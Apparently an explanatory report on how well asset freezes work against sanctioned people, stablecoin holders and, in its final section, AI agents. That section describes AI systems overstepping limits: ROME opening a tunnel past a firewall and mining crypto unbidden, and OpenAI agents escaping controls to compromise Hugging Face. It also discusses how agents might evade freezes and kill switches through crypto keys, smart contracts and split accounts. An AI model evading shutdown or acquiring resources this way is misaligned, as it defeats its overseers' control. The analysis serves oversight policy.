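Hidden assets most resemble leakage and are the hardest to measure. In 2017 Herman Gref, the chief executive of Sberbank, transferred $55 million of the assets in a $75 million family trust to his 24-year-old nephew, according to ICIJ, but a memo by the firm that managed the trust still called Gref the "effective controller". Neither man answered ICIJ's questions. Counting the $55 million as Gref's, rather than treating it as his nephew's, raises the estimate of targeted wealth and lowers the share that was frozen.

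In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments can freeze assets in a trust even if the sanctioned person has no direct legal connection to them, according to Online.ua's *The EU adopted a new decision on frozen assets related to Russia*. The case concerned companies and a yacht that Italy had frozen. If other governments use the ruling to freeze more trust assets, the frozen total will rise without any change in sanctioned people's wealth or where they keep it.

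Finally, some of the missing wealth may never have existed. An estimate of "up to $800 billion" could be too high by hundreds of billions, several times the amount frozen.

### Records that would narrow the range

A better estimate would start with each listed person. Governments would need to know the value of every asset the person held on the day before the listing, the country it was in, and what happened to it afterwards. Banks already have some of this information and could report the balance of each frozen account on three dates, such as 1 November 2021, the day of the listing and a month later. The balances would also show how much money left the account between those dates. Authorities could publish the totals without naming anyone.

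Governments could remove much of the double counting by giving each asset one identifying number, so that a share in a Luxembourg company and the Belgian deposit behind it appear as a single holding. They could also publish separate figures for people, companies and banks. If every country explained changes in its total the way SECO did in 2025, readers could at least tell new listings from late discoveries and rising share prices.

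None of this would reveal assets that nobody has connected with a listed person. Tax authorities and company registers could help identify some of these, and researchers could estimate others by investigating a random sample of listed people in depth. If researchers spent a year on 50 people and found that banks had frozen $3 billion of the $10 billion those people held in sanctioning countries, that 30 percent would be better evidence than any figure based on national totals. It would still be a maximum, because the researchers would miss some assets too.

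## How fast and complete are stablecoin freezes?

A stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens within about half an hour of a theft, while a bank usually takes hours or days to block a newly listed customer. But the issuer has to know which address holds the tokens, and it can't freeze money the owner has already moved into a currency that has no issuer. After thieves took about $6.36 billion from the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, companies froze about $2.7 billion, a little over 40 percent. In 2025, Israel published a list of 187 addresses it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the resulting freeze caught only about $1.5 million.

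A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The two largest are USDT, which the company Tether issues, and USDC, which Circle issues. Protos' *Crypto censorship tracker shows 3.7B frozen stablecoins and counting* puts the total value of USDT at $186 billion and of USDC at $74 billion. The tokens exist as entries on blockchains, public ledgers that show how many tokens each address holds. An address resembles an account number with no name attached, and any person or program that has its secret key can spend its tokens.

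### Who can freeze what

| Where the money is | Who can freeze it | What happened after the Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's balance at an exchange | The exchange | Binance stopped all customer withdrawals for about three days |
| Stablecoins at any address | The issuer | Issuers froze about $2.67 billion |
| Bitcoin or ether at a private address | Normally nobody | The thieves still held about $2.4 billion |

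A customer of an exchange is in much the same position as a customer of a bank. The exchange holds the tokens and keeps its own record of what it owes each customer, so it can refuse to pay out. Binance's suspension was a freeze that locked out every customer, even though the stolen money was already elsewhere.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens that it doesn't hold. The program that runs USDT blocks transfers from any address on a list, and Tether, the issuer, freezes an address by adding it to that list. Like a payment, the addition takes effect only once the blockchain has recorded it, so the holder can still spend the tokens until then.

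Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company can freeze them at a private address. Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI saw thieves converting stolen tokens into ether after a theft it blamed on North Korea. The FBI could only urge private firms to refuse transactions with the thieves' addresses.

In the one exception, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a group with emergency powers over a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. These made up about one percent of everything frozen.

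Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. Tether said it froze its share, more than $1.5 billion in USDT, within 30 minutes of the hack, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). The timing is Tether's own claim, but the amount suggests it did act quickly, since the thieves had every reason to convert those tokens first. Circle froze more than $800 million.

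The frozen stablecoins and the remaining bitcoin and ether add up to about $5.1 billion, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion unexplained. Some of that may be in other tokens, and falling prices may account for a little more.

Two weeks after the theft, the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). A judge will normally decide who gets the money.

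### How much had left before the freeze

The best evidence on leakage comes from Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*. They collected every freeze of USDT and USDC on the Ethereum blockchain from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded freezes the issuer later lifted, freezes meant to recover tokens sent to the wrong place, and addresses that belonged to shared services or had never held any of the tokens. This left 1,990 addresses for USDT and 123 for USDC.

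When the freezes took effect, the USDT addresses held about $1.41 billion and the USDC addresses about $108 million. But 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were already empty. Including those, about a fifth of the USDT addresses and a quarter of the USDC addresses held less than $1,000.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much money had left these addresses and when. They grouped transfers that followed one another within 107 seconds and counted the group as one outflow if it totaled at least $1,000 and at least 10 percent of the money available.

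| Time before the freeze | USDT outflows | USDT value | USDC value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 minutes | 9 | $25.7 million | None |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 494 | $150.9 million | $30.2 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,232 | $1.55 billion | $76.1 million |
| More than 88 days | 11,489 | $2.02 billion | $13.1 million |

The last-minute escapes were rare but large. Their median was $3.8 million, compared with about $70,000 or less for the earlier USDT outflows. One came 24 seconds before the freeze. However, nine cases are too few to show much about what is typical.

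The estimated share of USDT that escaped depends almost entirely on how far back one counts outflows. Outflows in the last four minutes before a freeze equal about 2 percent of the money that either left or was still there to freeze. The share rises to 11 percent over the last 26.5 hours and 55 percent over the last 88 days.

### Was the earlier money running away?

Wu and colleagues count outflows up to 88 days before a freeze as possible evasion and exclude older ones because their link to the freeze is too weak. Their count may still include a lot of ordinary spending.

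Suppose a fraudster receives $100,000 a week at one address and always passes it on two days later. Tether then freezes the address. The fraudster didn't know a freeze was coming, but the study would count about 12 outflows worth $1.2 million in the previous 88 days, even though the address never held more than $100,000.

The study's 6,232 outflows of USDT between 26.5 hours and 88 days came from 517 addresses, an average of about 12 each. An owner who fears a freeze would be more likely to empty the address once. The nine last-minute outflows, by contrast, each came from a different address.

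The total also depends on how an outflow is defined. Requiring an outflow to take at least 90 percent of the money available, instead of 10 percent, reduces the number of outflows across all dates by 62 percent. Wu and colleagues don't compare the frozen addresses with similar ones that were never frozen. Such a comparison, like those in the studies of Russian banks, would help separate flight from routine business.

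The paper calls its measurements conservative lower bounds because it has no data on private arrangements and some of its records are incomplete. That description is fair for the last few minutes but not for the 88-day total. The total also doesn't subtract tokens that an issuer later froze at another address, so some of this money may not have escaped.

Only 41 of the 2,113 frozen addresses appeared on OFAC's public sanctions list. Wu and colleagues say that over 94 percent of the freezes had no matching OFAC listing, but their counts imply about 98 percent. They linked another 139 addresses to court cases and 461 to a pattern typical of phishing, but could not explain the remaining roughly 70 percent.

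The study is therefore mainly about thieves and fraudsters, who probably move money quickly whether or not they expect a freeze. A sanctioned company that uses stablecoins to pay suppliers might behave differently. The study also leaves out the Tron blockchain, which carried more than $82 billion of USDT in early 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tether Freezes $182 Million In USDT Across Five Tron Wallets*.

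Of the $4.05 billion that left the frozen addresses at any time, 88 percent went to addresses that Wu and colleagues could not identify. Regulated exchanges were the largest identified group of recipients. They received $309 million, which they could have frozen on arrival if they had recognised it.

### The delay inside Tether

AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* estimates that owners moved more than $78 million of USDT on Tron and Ethereum after Tether had started a freeze but before it took effect. In one example, the gap lasted 44 minutes.

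AMLBot sells tools for checking crypto transactions, so it has a commercial reason to make the problem look serious. But Wu and colleagues, who are academics, found something similar, counting 116 sizeable outflows from Ethereum addresses during these gaps, worth $73.7 million, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. In one case the freeze took more than three hours to be recorded, and 100,000 USDT left in the meantime. Eight other attempts to freeze USDT failed outright between October 2021 and February 2024.

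AMLBot's estimate covers two blockchains but is only slightly higher than the academics' figure for one of them. Either little money escaped this way on Tron, or AMLBot used stricter criteria or a shorter period.

Tether said in the second half of 2025 that it had frozen more than $2.9 billion in total. AMLBot's $78 million is less than 3 percent of that. If Tether's account of the Binance freeze is right, the company has since acted faster than it did in the 44-minute case.

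### When the issuer does not act

Tether checks the customers who buy tokens from it directly but, unlike a bank, does not check everyone who later holds the tokens. It therefore depends on governments and tracing firms to connect an address with a person, and even then it may not freeze the address.

ICIJ describes an address that belonged to Huione, a Cambodian financial group. In May 2025 the US Treasury called Huione a money-laundering concern and proposed cutting it off from the American financial system. The address became active on 29 August and had sent out at least $1.4 billion in USDT by mid-October. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, two tracing firms that work with Tether, had labelled it as Huione's. The US ban took effect on 17 November, and Tether had still not frozen the address when ICIJ reported on it.

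Tether told ICIJ that it coordinates freezes with law enforcement and doesn't act on outsiders' labels alone, and that freezing too early can damage an investigation. That is a reasonable argument for waiting a few days while detectives follow the money, but it is harder to accept for $1.4 billion over several weeks, some of it from fraud victims. However, the head of one tracing firm said Tether, which is based in El Salvador, had no legal duty to block the money.

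Tether has become much more willing to act on sanctions. When OFAC listed the crypto service Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle immediately froze about 75,000 USDC, but Tether refused to act without an order from law enforcement, according to Protos. By late 2023 it was freezing batches of addresses at the request of the FBI and the US Secret Service. Tether now says it has "long followed" OFAC's guidelines on the SDN List, despite its refusal in 2022.

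| Target | When the issuer acted | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash, August 2022 | Circle: immediately after the listing | About $75,000 |
| Garantex, a Russian exchange, March 2025 | Tether: almost three years after the listing | $23 million |
| 187 addresses on an Israeli list, September 2025 | Tether: after publication, at 39 of the addresses | About $1.5 million |
| Iran's central bank, April 2026 | Tether: the day before OFAC listed the addresses | Over $344 million |

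The Iranian central bank's money was at two addresses. OFAC and US law enforcement gave Tether information about them before announcing anything, so Tether froze the money before the listing and the bank had no public warning. CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%* (2026) says the bank had accumulated $507 million in USDT. If so, the freeze caught about two-thirds of it, though the bank may have spent some of the rest long before.

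The Israeli list had a very different result. MEXC's Indonesian-language news page *Pengawasan Terhadap Tether Meningkat Setelah Laporan Menghubungkan IRGC dengan Aliran USDT* reports that TRM Labs traced almost $1 billion in transfers, mostly in USDT, by entities linked to the Revolutionary Guards since early 2023. That figure adds up almost three years of payments, while the $1.5 million is what 39 addresses held on the day Tether froze them, so the two figures don't show what share of the Guards' money escaped. But freezing addresses that people use mainly to pass money on will rarely catch much.

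In September 2026, a report by Democratic investigators in the US Senate accused Tether of repeatedly failing to freeze addresses despite public information linking them to Iran or terrorist groups (The Block, *Tether’s USDT at center of Iran’s shadow banking network*, 2026). The report was based on 846 blocked wallets linked to Iran. Tether replied that it had helped freeze $550 million linked to Iran over the past year. It later said that it froze addresses an average of four weeks before OFAC listed them, and that in 99 percent of cases it did so before Chainalysis had labelled them. Nobody seems to have checked either claim independently.

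Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, also said that the freezes had cut Iranian use of stablecoins by 94 percent since 2023. TRM Labs found that USDT's share of the volume in wallets it attributes to Iran fell from 67 percent in 2025 to 14 percent by August 2026. This only partly supports his claim, because most of the volume in those wallets was by then in other assets. Some Iranian users may have responded to the freezes by switching to currencies Tether can't block.

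### Garantex and the exchange that replaced it

OFAC sanctioned Garantex, a crypto exchange with most of its business in Russia, in April 2022. It kept operating for almost three years. In March 2025 the US Secret Service and European police took down its website, and Tether helped freeze $23 million.

Garantex suspended its services, but the business soon continued under another name. When OFAC listed a new exchange, Grinex, in August 2025, it said that Garantex's employees had created Grinex to get round sanctions and that the exchange had already handled billions of dollars in transfers. According to OFAC, the operators used a rouble-linked token issued by a Kyrgyz company to return money to Garantex customers who had lost access to their funds.

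The freeze seems to have held, since there is no sign that anyone got the $23 million out of the frozen addresses. But customers could receive equivalent value in a token that Tether did not control, from an issuer with no reason to obey the US government. The new exchange could also earn fees on new trades.

Like BNP Paribas's payments, the billions in transfers are a running total, so they can't be compared with the $23 million. The freeze took some of the exchange's money but left its staff and customers in place.

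### Code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash posed a harder legal problem than Garantex because part of it had no operator. It is a set of programs on Ethereum that mix many users' tokens, making it hard to tell whose money is whose. North Korean hackers were among its users. In 2020, its developers gave up the power to change the main programs, so no one could stop those programs or turn a user away.

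OFAC can block only property. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own or control them, and that OFAC had therefore exceeded its powers by blocking them. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

The ruling applied only to the code, so OFAC can still block the hackers' own tokens as property. An issuer can also freeze its stablecoins inside such a program, as Circle did in 2022, although some of those tokens presumably belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Neither OFAC nor an issuer can freeze the ether in the same program.

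Mixing services also seem to matter less than their reputation suggests. In Wu and colleagues' data, mixing services and exchanges that don't ask for identification received about 1 percent of the money that left frozen addresses, and Tornado Cash received only $240,000. The true share could be higher because many recipients remain unidentified.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The US GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires approved stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy their tokens and to comply with lawful orders to block them. It also treats issuers as financial institutions under the main US anti-money-laundering law. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

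The US puts pressure on foreign issuers such as Tether through American exchanges, which may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless the company can and does carry out lawful US orders.

The duty to freeze starts with an order, so it probably would not have forced Tether to act on the tracing firms' labels for the Huione address. It also doesn't enable an issuer to freeze bitcoin or ether. Wu and colleagues argue that even a willing issuer with better procedures will sometimes freeze funds too late, because its freeze still has to be recorded like any other transaction. They expect heavier penalties to make issuers try harder and spend more to get their freezes recorded in time.

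### Freezes that last

Once a freeze takes effect, it usually stays in force. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, says that Tether has removed only 3.6 percent of blocked addresses from its list. CoinTurk's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*, a Turkish news report, describes a study by the analysis firm BitOK, which found that Tether later released 19 percent by value of the USDT it froze on Ethereum in the year to May 2025. The share for the following year was 1.2 percent, although the owners of those funds had had less time to appeal.

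These low rates could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that its mistakes are hard to correct. In January 2026 it froze about $182 million at five addresses on Tron without giving a reason. An owner who wants the money back may need police reports and court orders from more than one country.

Unlike a bank holding blocked dollars, Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to someone else, such as a theft victim or a government. For the original holder, this is closer to confiscation than to a freeze. In 2025 Tether destroyed $698 million of the $1.26 billion it froze, according to Protos. Tether says it has reissued about $1.28 billion, out of more than $7 billion frozen. Its lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20 percent in some cases, CoinTurk reports, citing Bloomberg.

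A blocked address can still receive USDT, but nobody can send the tokens out again. BitOK found that people sent $65.7 million in USDT to 463 addresses after Tether blocked them, and Tether later destroyed those tokens as well.

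## Could a freeze stop an AI agent from spending?

A freeze could probably stop an AI agent from spending stablecoins, or money at a bank or crypto exchange, if someone noticed the problem before the money was gone. It could not stop the agent from spending bitcoin or ether if the agent had the secret key. These are inferences from how freezes have worked on other targets, since as of December 2026 there seems to be no public case of anyone freezing money because an AI agent controlled it.

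### Payment systems as an off switch

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* proposes using payment systems to control AI agents, some of which may resist being shut down. Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, published the post in September 2025 on the Bank's staff blog, which carries employees' own views and not Bank policy.

An AI agent may run on cloud servers in several countries, with no single off switch. But to do much in the world, it usually has to buy something, such as computing power, advertising or human labour. Denton describes finance as "concentrated, detectable, and excludable", meaning that a few institutions carry most payments and can see and refuse them. If agents come to depend on Visa, SWIFT or the payment company Stripe, cutting off that access would act as a "kill switch". Officials could restore access if their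 fears proved exaggerated.

Under his proposals, owners might have to register the accounts their agents control, and regulators could cap the value or number of an agent's payments. Authorities could also have the power to cut off agents in high-risk situations before any emergency. That could save a lot of time, because governments have usually taken longer to decide on a freeze than to write the order.

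Denton claims that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy without access to finance. That is plausible for an agent that runs a business, but too strong for one that breaks into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* mentions no payments in its account of the incident.

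### What crypto changes

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that crypto removes much of this control. A bank can refuse a payment because the money has to pass through it, and can often reverse a mistaken one. Normally no company can do either with bitcoin or ether held at a private address.

An agent can also put its money into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. Suppose an agent deposits $20,000 as a reward for a stolen password, and its owner shuts the agent down the next day. A thief could still deliver the password and collect the reward, because the contract can pay out without the agent.

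Marino and Juels accept that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and firms that keep customers' keys can sometimes block money, but they expect some agents to find services with weaker controls. Denton relies on the same companies to address the crypto problem, and he expects large intermediaries to emerge even in systems designed to do without them.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) gives some evidence that the bodies overseeing crypto services can stop funds from moving. In November 2025, during an attack on the crypto trading service Balancer, the board that governs Gnosis Bridge temporarily stopped several tokens from leaving the bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains. But the emergency committee at Curve, another trading service, can't freeze deposits or withdrawals.

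The practical disagreement is about how much an agent can buy without dealing with a regulated company. Denton says most procurement and hiring still depend on the regulated system, but direct payments are growing. The crypto exchange Coinbase developed x402, a standard that lets an agent pay a website from a crypto wallet in about the time a page takes to load. x402 had processed more than 100 million transactions by the end of 2025, according to Currency's *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026).

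An agent that pays this way doesn't have to exchange its tokens for dollars first, so an exchange can't stop it. But Marino and Juels describe x402 as a way to charge agents in stablecoins, which an issuer can freeze. If agents mostly pay in stablecoins, a few issuers could gain much of the control that banks have now.

### Who runs the servers?

A government may not need to freeze an agent's money if it can get someone to switch the agent off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but it doesn't make the agent harder to shut down, because whoever runs its servers can still turn them off.

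This doesn't really contradict Marino and Juels, who write about control of the money. Juels also co-edited the survey, which warns that combining agents with decentralised systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". Some developers already offer to run agents on a decentralised network of secure hardware, where it may be much harder to find one operator who can shut an agent down.

If an agent runs on an ordinary cloud account and its owner cooperates, switching it off or cancelling its passwords would usually be quicker than a freeze, and the owner would keep the money. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent uses.

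A freeze is more useful if the owner is unknown or refuses to help, or if the agent has copied itself to servers that nobody is watching. It could even help shut the agent down, but only if the agent pays its own bills. If its servers cost $500 a day, $50,000 would pay for 100 days, and a freeze that left it with $5,000 would cut that to ten.

### What the ROME agent did

One widely reported case involves ROME, an experimental agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training. Press reports describe it as an AI that went looking for money, but the original paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), doesn't say that ROME obtained any.

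According to the paper, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in, but when they compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs, they found that the agent's own actions had caused the traffic. In one instance, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had also diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though its instructions didn't call for either action.

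The paper's account of the incident mentions no wallet, sum of money, payment or freeze. Mined coins normally go to an address, but the paper doesn't identify the address's owner or report whether any coins arrived.

Later accounts added details. Currency says that ROME concluded more computing power would bring better results, and that it was "acquiring financial resources". The paper reports no such reasoning, and the mining took computing power away from training. Marino and Juels say the agent opened network tunnels to mine, but the paper doesn't link the tunnel to the mining.

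Freezing an account would probably not have stopped ROME, because it was using its developers' processors without having to pay for them. The firewall and logs exposed it. The case shows that an agent can, without being told to, start activity that might earn money, but it provides no evidence about how well a freeze would work.

### How an agent differs from an oligarch or a bank

There are no real cases of a freeze aimed at an AI agent, so the best available guide is a comparison with the people and banks whose assets governments have already tried to freeze.

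| | Sanctioned oligarch or bank | AI agent | Effect on a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Often weeks or months | Possibly none | Easier |
| Legal identity | A name that banks can search for | None of its own | Harder, especially in crypto |
| Holdings | Often hundreds of millions or more | Probably far smaller | Harder to notice, but less to lose |
| Speed of payment | Minutes to months, depending on the asset | Seconds, at any hour | Harder |
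| Number of accounts | Many, often through companies and trusts | Few at banks, almost unlimited in crypto | Easier at banks, harder in crypto |
| Need for income | Oligarchs can live on savings; banks need new business | Must pay for computing unless someone else does | Usually easier |
| Helpers | Relatives, lawyers, friendly governments | Its operator and anyone it can hire | Easier, unless a state or criminal group runs it |

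Whether a freeze could stop an AI agent from spending probably depends mostly on where the agent keeps its money. A bank has to check the identity of the person or company that owns an account, so it can block the account even if it doesn't know about the agent. A crypto address requires no identity check, and an agent can create a new one within seconds. A token issuer could therefore freeze every address it knew about and still miss most of the agent's money.

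Libya's billions were easy to find. An agent with $50,000 would be harder to find because it would look like any small business, but it could usually do less harm by spending the money. Some agents could become rich, though. Marino and Juels describe one called Terminal of Truths, whose wallet held a joke cryptocurrency that rose in value to more than $1 million after the agent promoted it.

An agent would probably get less warning than Russia's businessmen did, since its bank could close the account without any public debate. But once a threat is public, an agent that follows the news could immediately send its whole balance elsewhere, whereas Abramovich's trustees had to draft and sign deeds.

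An AI agent's greatest weakness is its lack of reliable helpers. Suleiman Kerimov could rely on his nephew for years, but a stranger whom an agent hires online might keep the money or report the agent to the police. Smart contracts may reduce this problem by guaranteeing that the stranger gets paid, as Marino and Juels point out, but the stranger could still go to the police. An agent run by North Korea would have the same front companies and human helpers as any other North Korean scheme, so its position would be much closer to an oligarch's.

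### How much could an agent spend before the block?

The maximum loss depends on how much money the agent has, how fast it is allowed to spend it and how long the block takes:

maximum loss = the smaller of (balance) and (permitted spending per day × days until the block)

Suppose an agent controls $50,000. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate from real cases. One minute represents an automated block, and 44 minutes is the delay in AMLBot's example of a slow Tether freeze. One day represents a fast bank, and ten days a slow one.

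| Time until the block | No spending limit | $5,000 a day, released evenly | $5,000 per calendar day, all available at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $50,000 | $3.47 | $10,000 |
| 44 minutes | $50,000 | $153 | $10,000 |
| 1 day | $50,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 days | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The formula gives the figures in the third column, which assume the wallet releases the money gradually. An ordinary daily limit is less strict because the agent could spend $10,000 within a minute, with $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after.

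In this example, a spending limit does more to protect the money than a faster freeze, until the delay is long enough for the agent to empty the account anyway. With either kind of limit, a bank that takes a whole day to act still saves at least $40,000, while even a one-minute block may save nothing if there is no limit.

The delay should be measured from when the agent begins to misuse the money, not from when someone orders a freeze. If nobody notices for ten days, the bank's one-minute response makes little difference. The spending limit also has to cover all the agent's accounts together. Otherwise, an agent that splits the $50,000 equally among ten accounts, each with a $5,000 daily limit, can spend everything on the first day.

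An AI agent can lose a large sum in a single payment. According to Marino and Juels, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone about $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. No authority could have frozen the money in time, but a $1,000 limit on each payment would have blocked the transfer. In another case, an attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending him $100,000 in ether. Freezing the agent's wallet afterwards would have protected only what was left in it.

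*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting spending caps, time limits and emergency cancellation as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work if the software directing the agent misbehaves. In *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026), See and Tan, who work for Singapore's central bank and its digital regulator, also want safeguards that don't depend on constant human supervision. They note regulators' concern that faster payments leave less time to stop a forbidden transfer.

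A late block can still cut off future income. If the agent has already spent its $50,000 but earns $2,000 a day, blocking the account on day ten would keep $60,000 from it over the next 30 days, as long as customers kept paying into the same account.

A freeze may catch very little when a crypto business passes money on quickly. Mondaq's *Following The Funds* describes a wallet that received about $357.59 million and sent out about $357.58 million. Freezing it at the end would have caught only about $10,000, but freezing it a year earlier might have disrupted a large flow of payments. The owner could have opened another wallet, but would have had to tell everyone paying into the old one.

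### Whom would the order name?

Governments could probably freeze an agent's money under existing law, but the order would have to name a person, a company or some property rather than the agent. OFAC has no separate sanctions regime for AI and applies its ordinary rules, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026). Those rules define a "person" as an individual or an entity (Steptoe, *OFAC Sanctions And Digital Assets*, 2026), and software on its own doesn't clearly fit either term.

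If a listed businessman uses an AI agent to manage his money, US law already blocks that money without a new order. He can't avoid the freeze by giving the agent the only key, because OFAC looks at "practical and economic realities", according to WilmerHale's *50 Percent Is Not Enough*. As with a hidden trust, the difficulty is that somebody has to connect the address with the man.

If the operator isn't under sanctions, the government needs grounds to list him. OFAC has listed people behind other technology-based schemes. Holland & Knight (2026) report that in March 2026 it listed six individuals and two entities for helping North Koreans get remote IT jobs. OFAC can also publish a listed party's crypto addresses, as it did for Iran's central bank.

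It would be much harder to apply these rules to an agent whose operator nobody can identify. The Tornado Cash ruling covered only programs that nobody could own. People can own tokens, but OFAC would still have to show that a sanctioned person had an interest in the ones the agent held. Prosecutors might have an easier route, because a court can authorise the seizure of property linked to a crime, as one did with Abramovich's jets, so they might not need to find the operator first.

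Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers threats that come largely from abroad and property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest. If a company in Ohio lost control of its own AI agent and no foreigner had an interest in the money, OFAC might have no power to block it.

Private firms would still have good reasons to act. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), lawyers including two former federal prosecutors consider who would be liable if an agent paid a sanctioned party. They expect the authorities to ask who authorised the payment, who could have stopped it and who benefited. The authorities would probably look first to the company that deployed the agent. A wallet provider that held the keys or approved transactions could also be liable, as could a stablecoin issuer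 able to freeze the tokens. OFAC can impose civil penalties even if nobody intended to break the law.

In December 2025, OFAC settled for more than $3.1 million with Exodus, which makes wallet software but doesn't hold its customers' money. Mondaq's *OFAC–Exodus Settlement* says the case concerned customer support that helped Iranian users reach crypto exchanges. OFAC can therefore penalise a company that only supplies software, but a penalty doesn't give the company a way to freeze money in its customers' wallets.

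The rules for stablecoin issuers are still incomplete. National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* describes an April 2026 proposal on their sanctions duties. Those duties would take effect 12 months after the final rule. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US banking regulator, issued a final rule under the GENIUS Act but left sanctions to separate rules, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*.

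OFAC does not appear to have published guidance specifically about AI agents either. In July 2026, Enzer and colleagues were still advising companies to prepare before "the first enforcement action". A bank can already block a payment or close an account at its customer's request, so the company in Ohio would probably do better to call its bank than to wait for OFAC.
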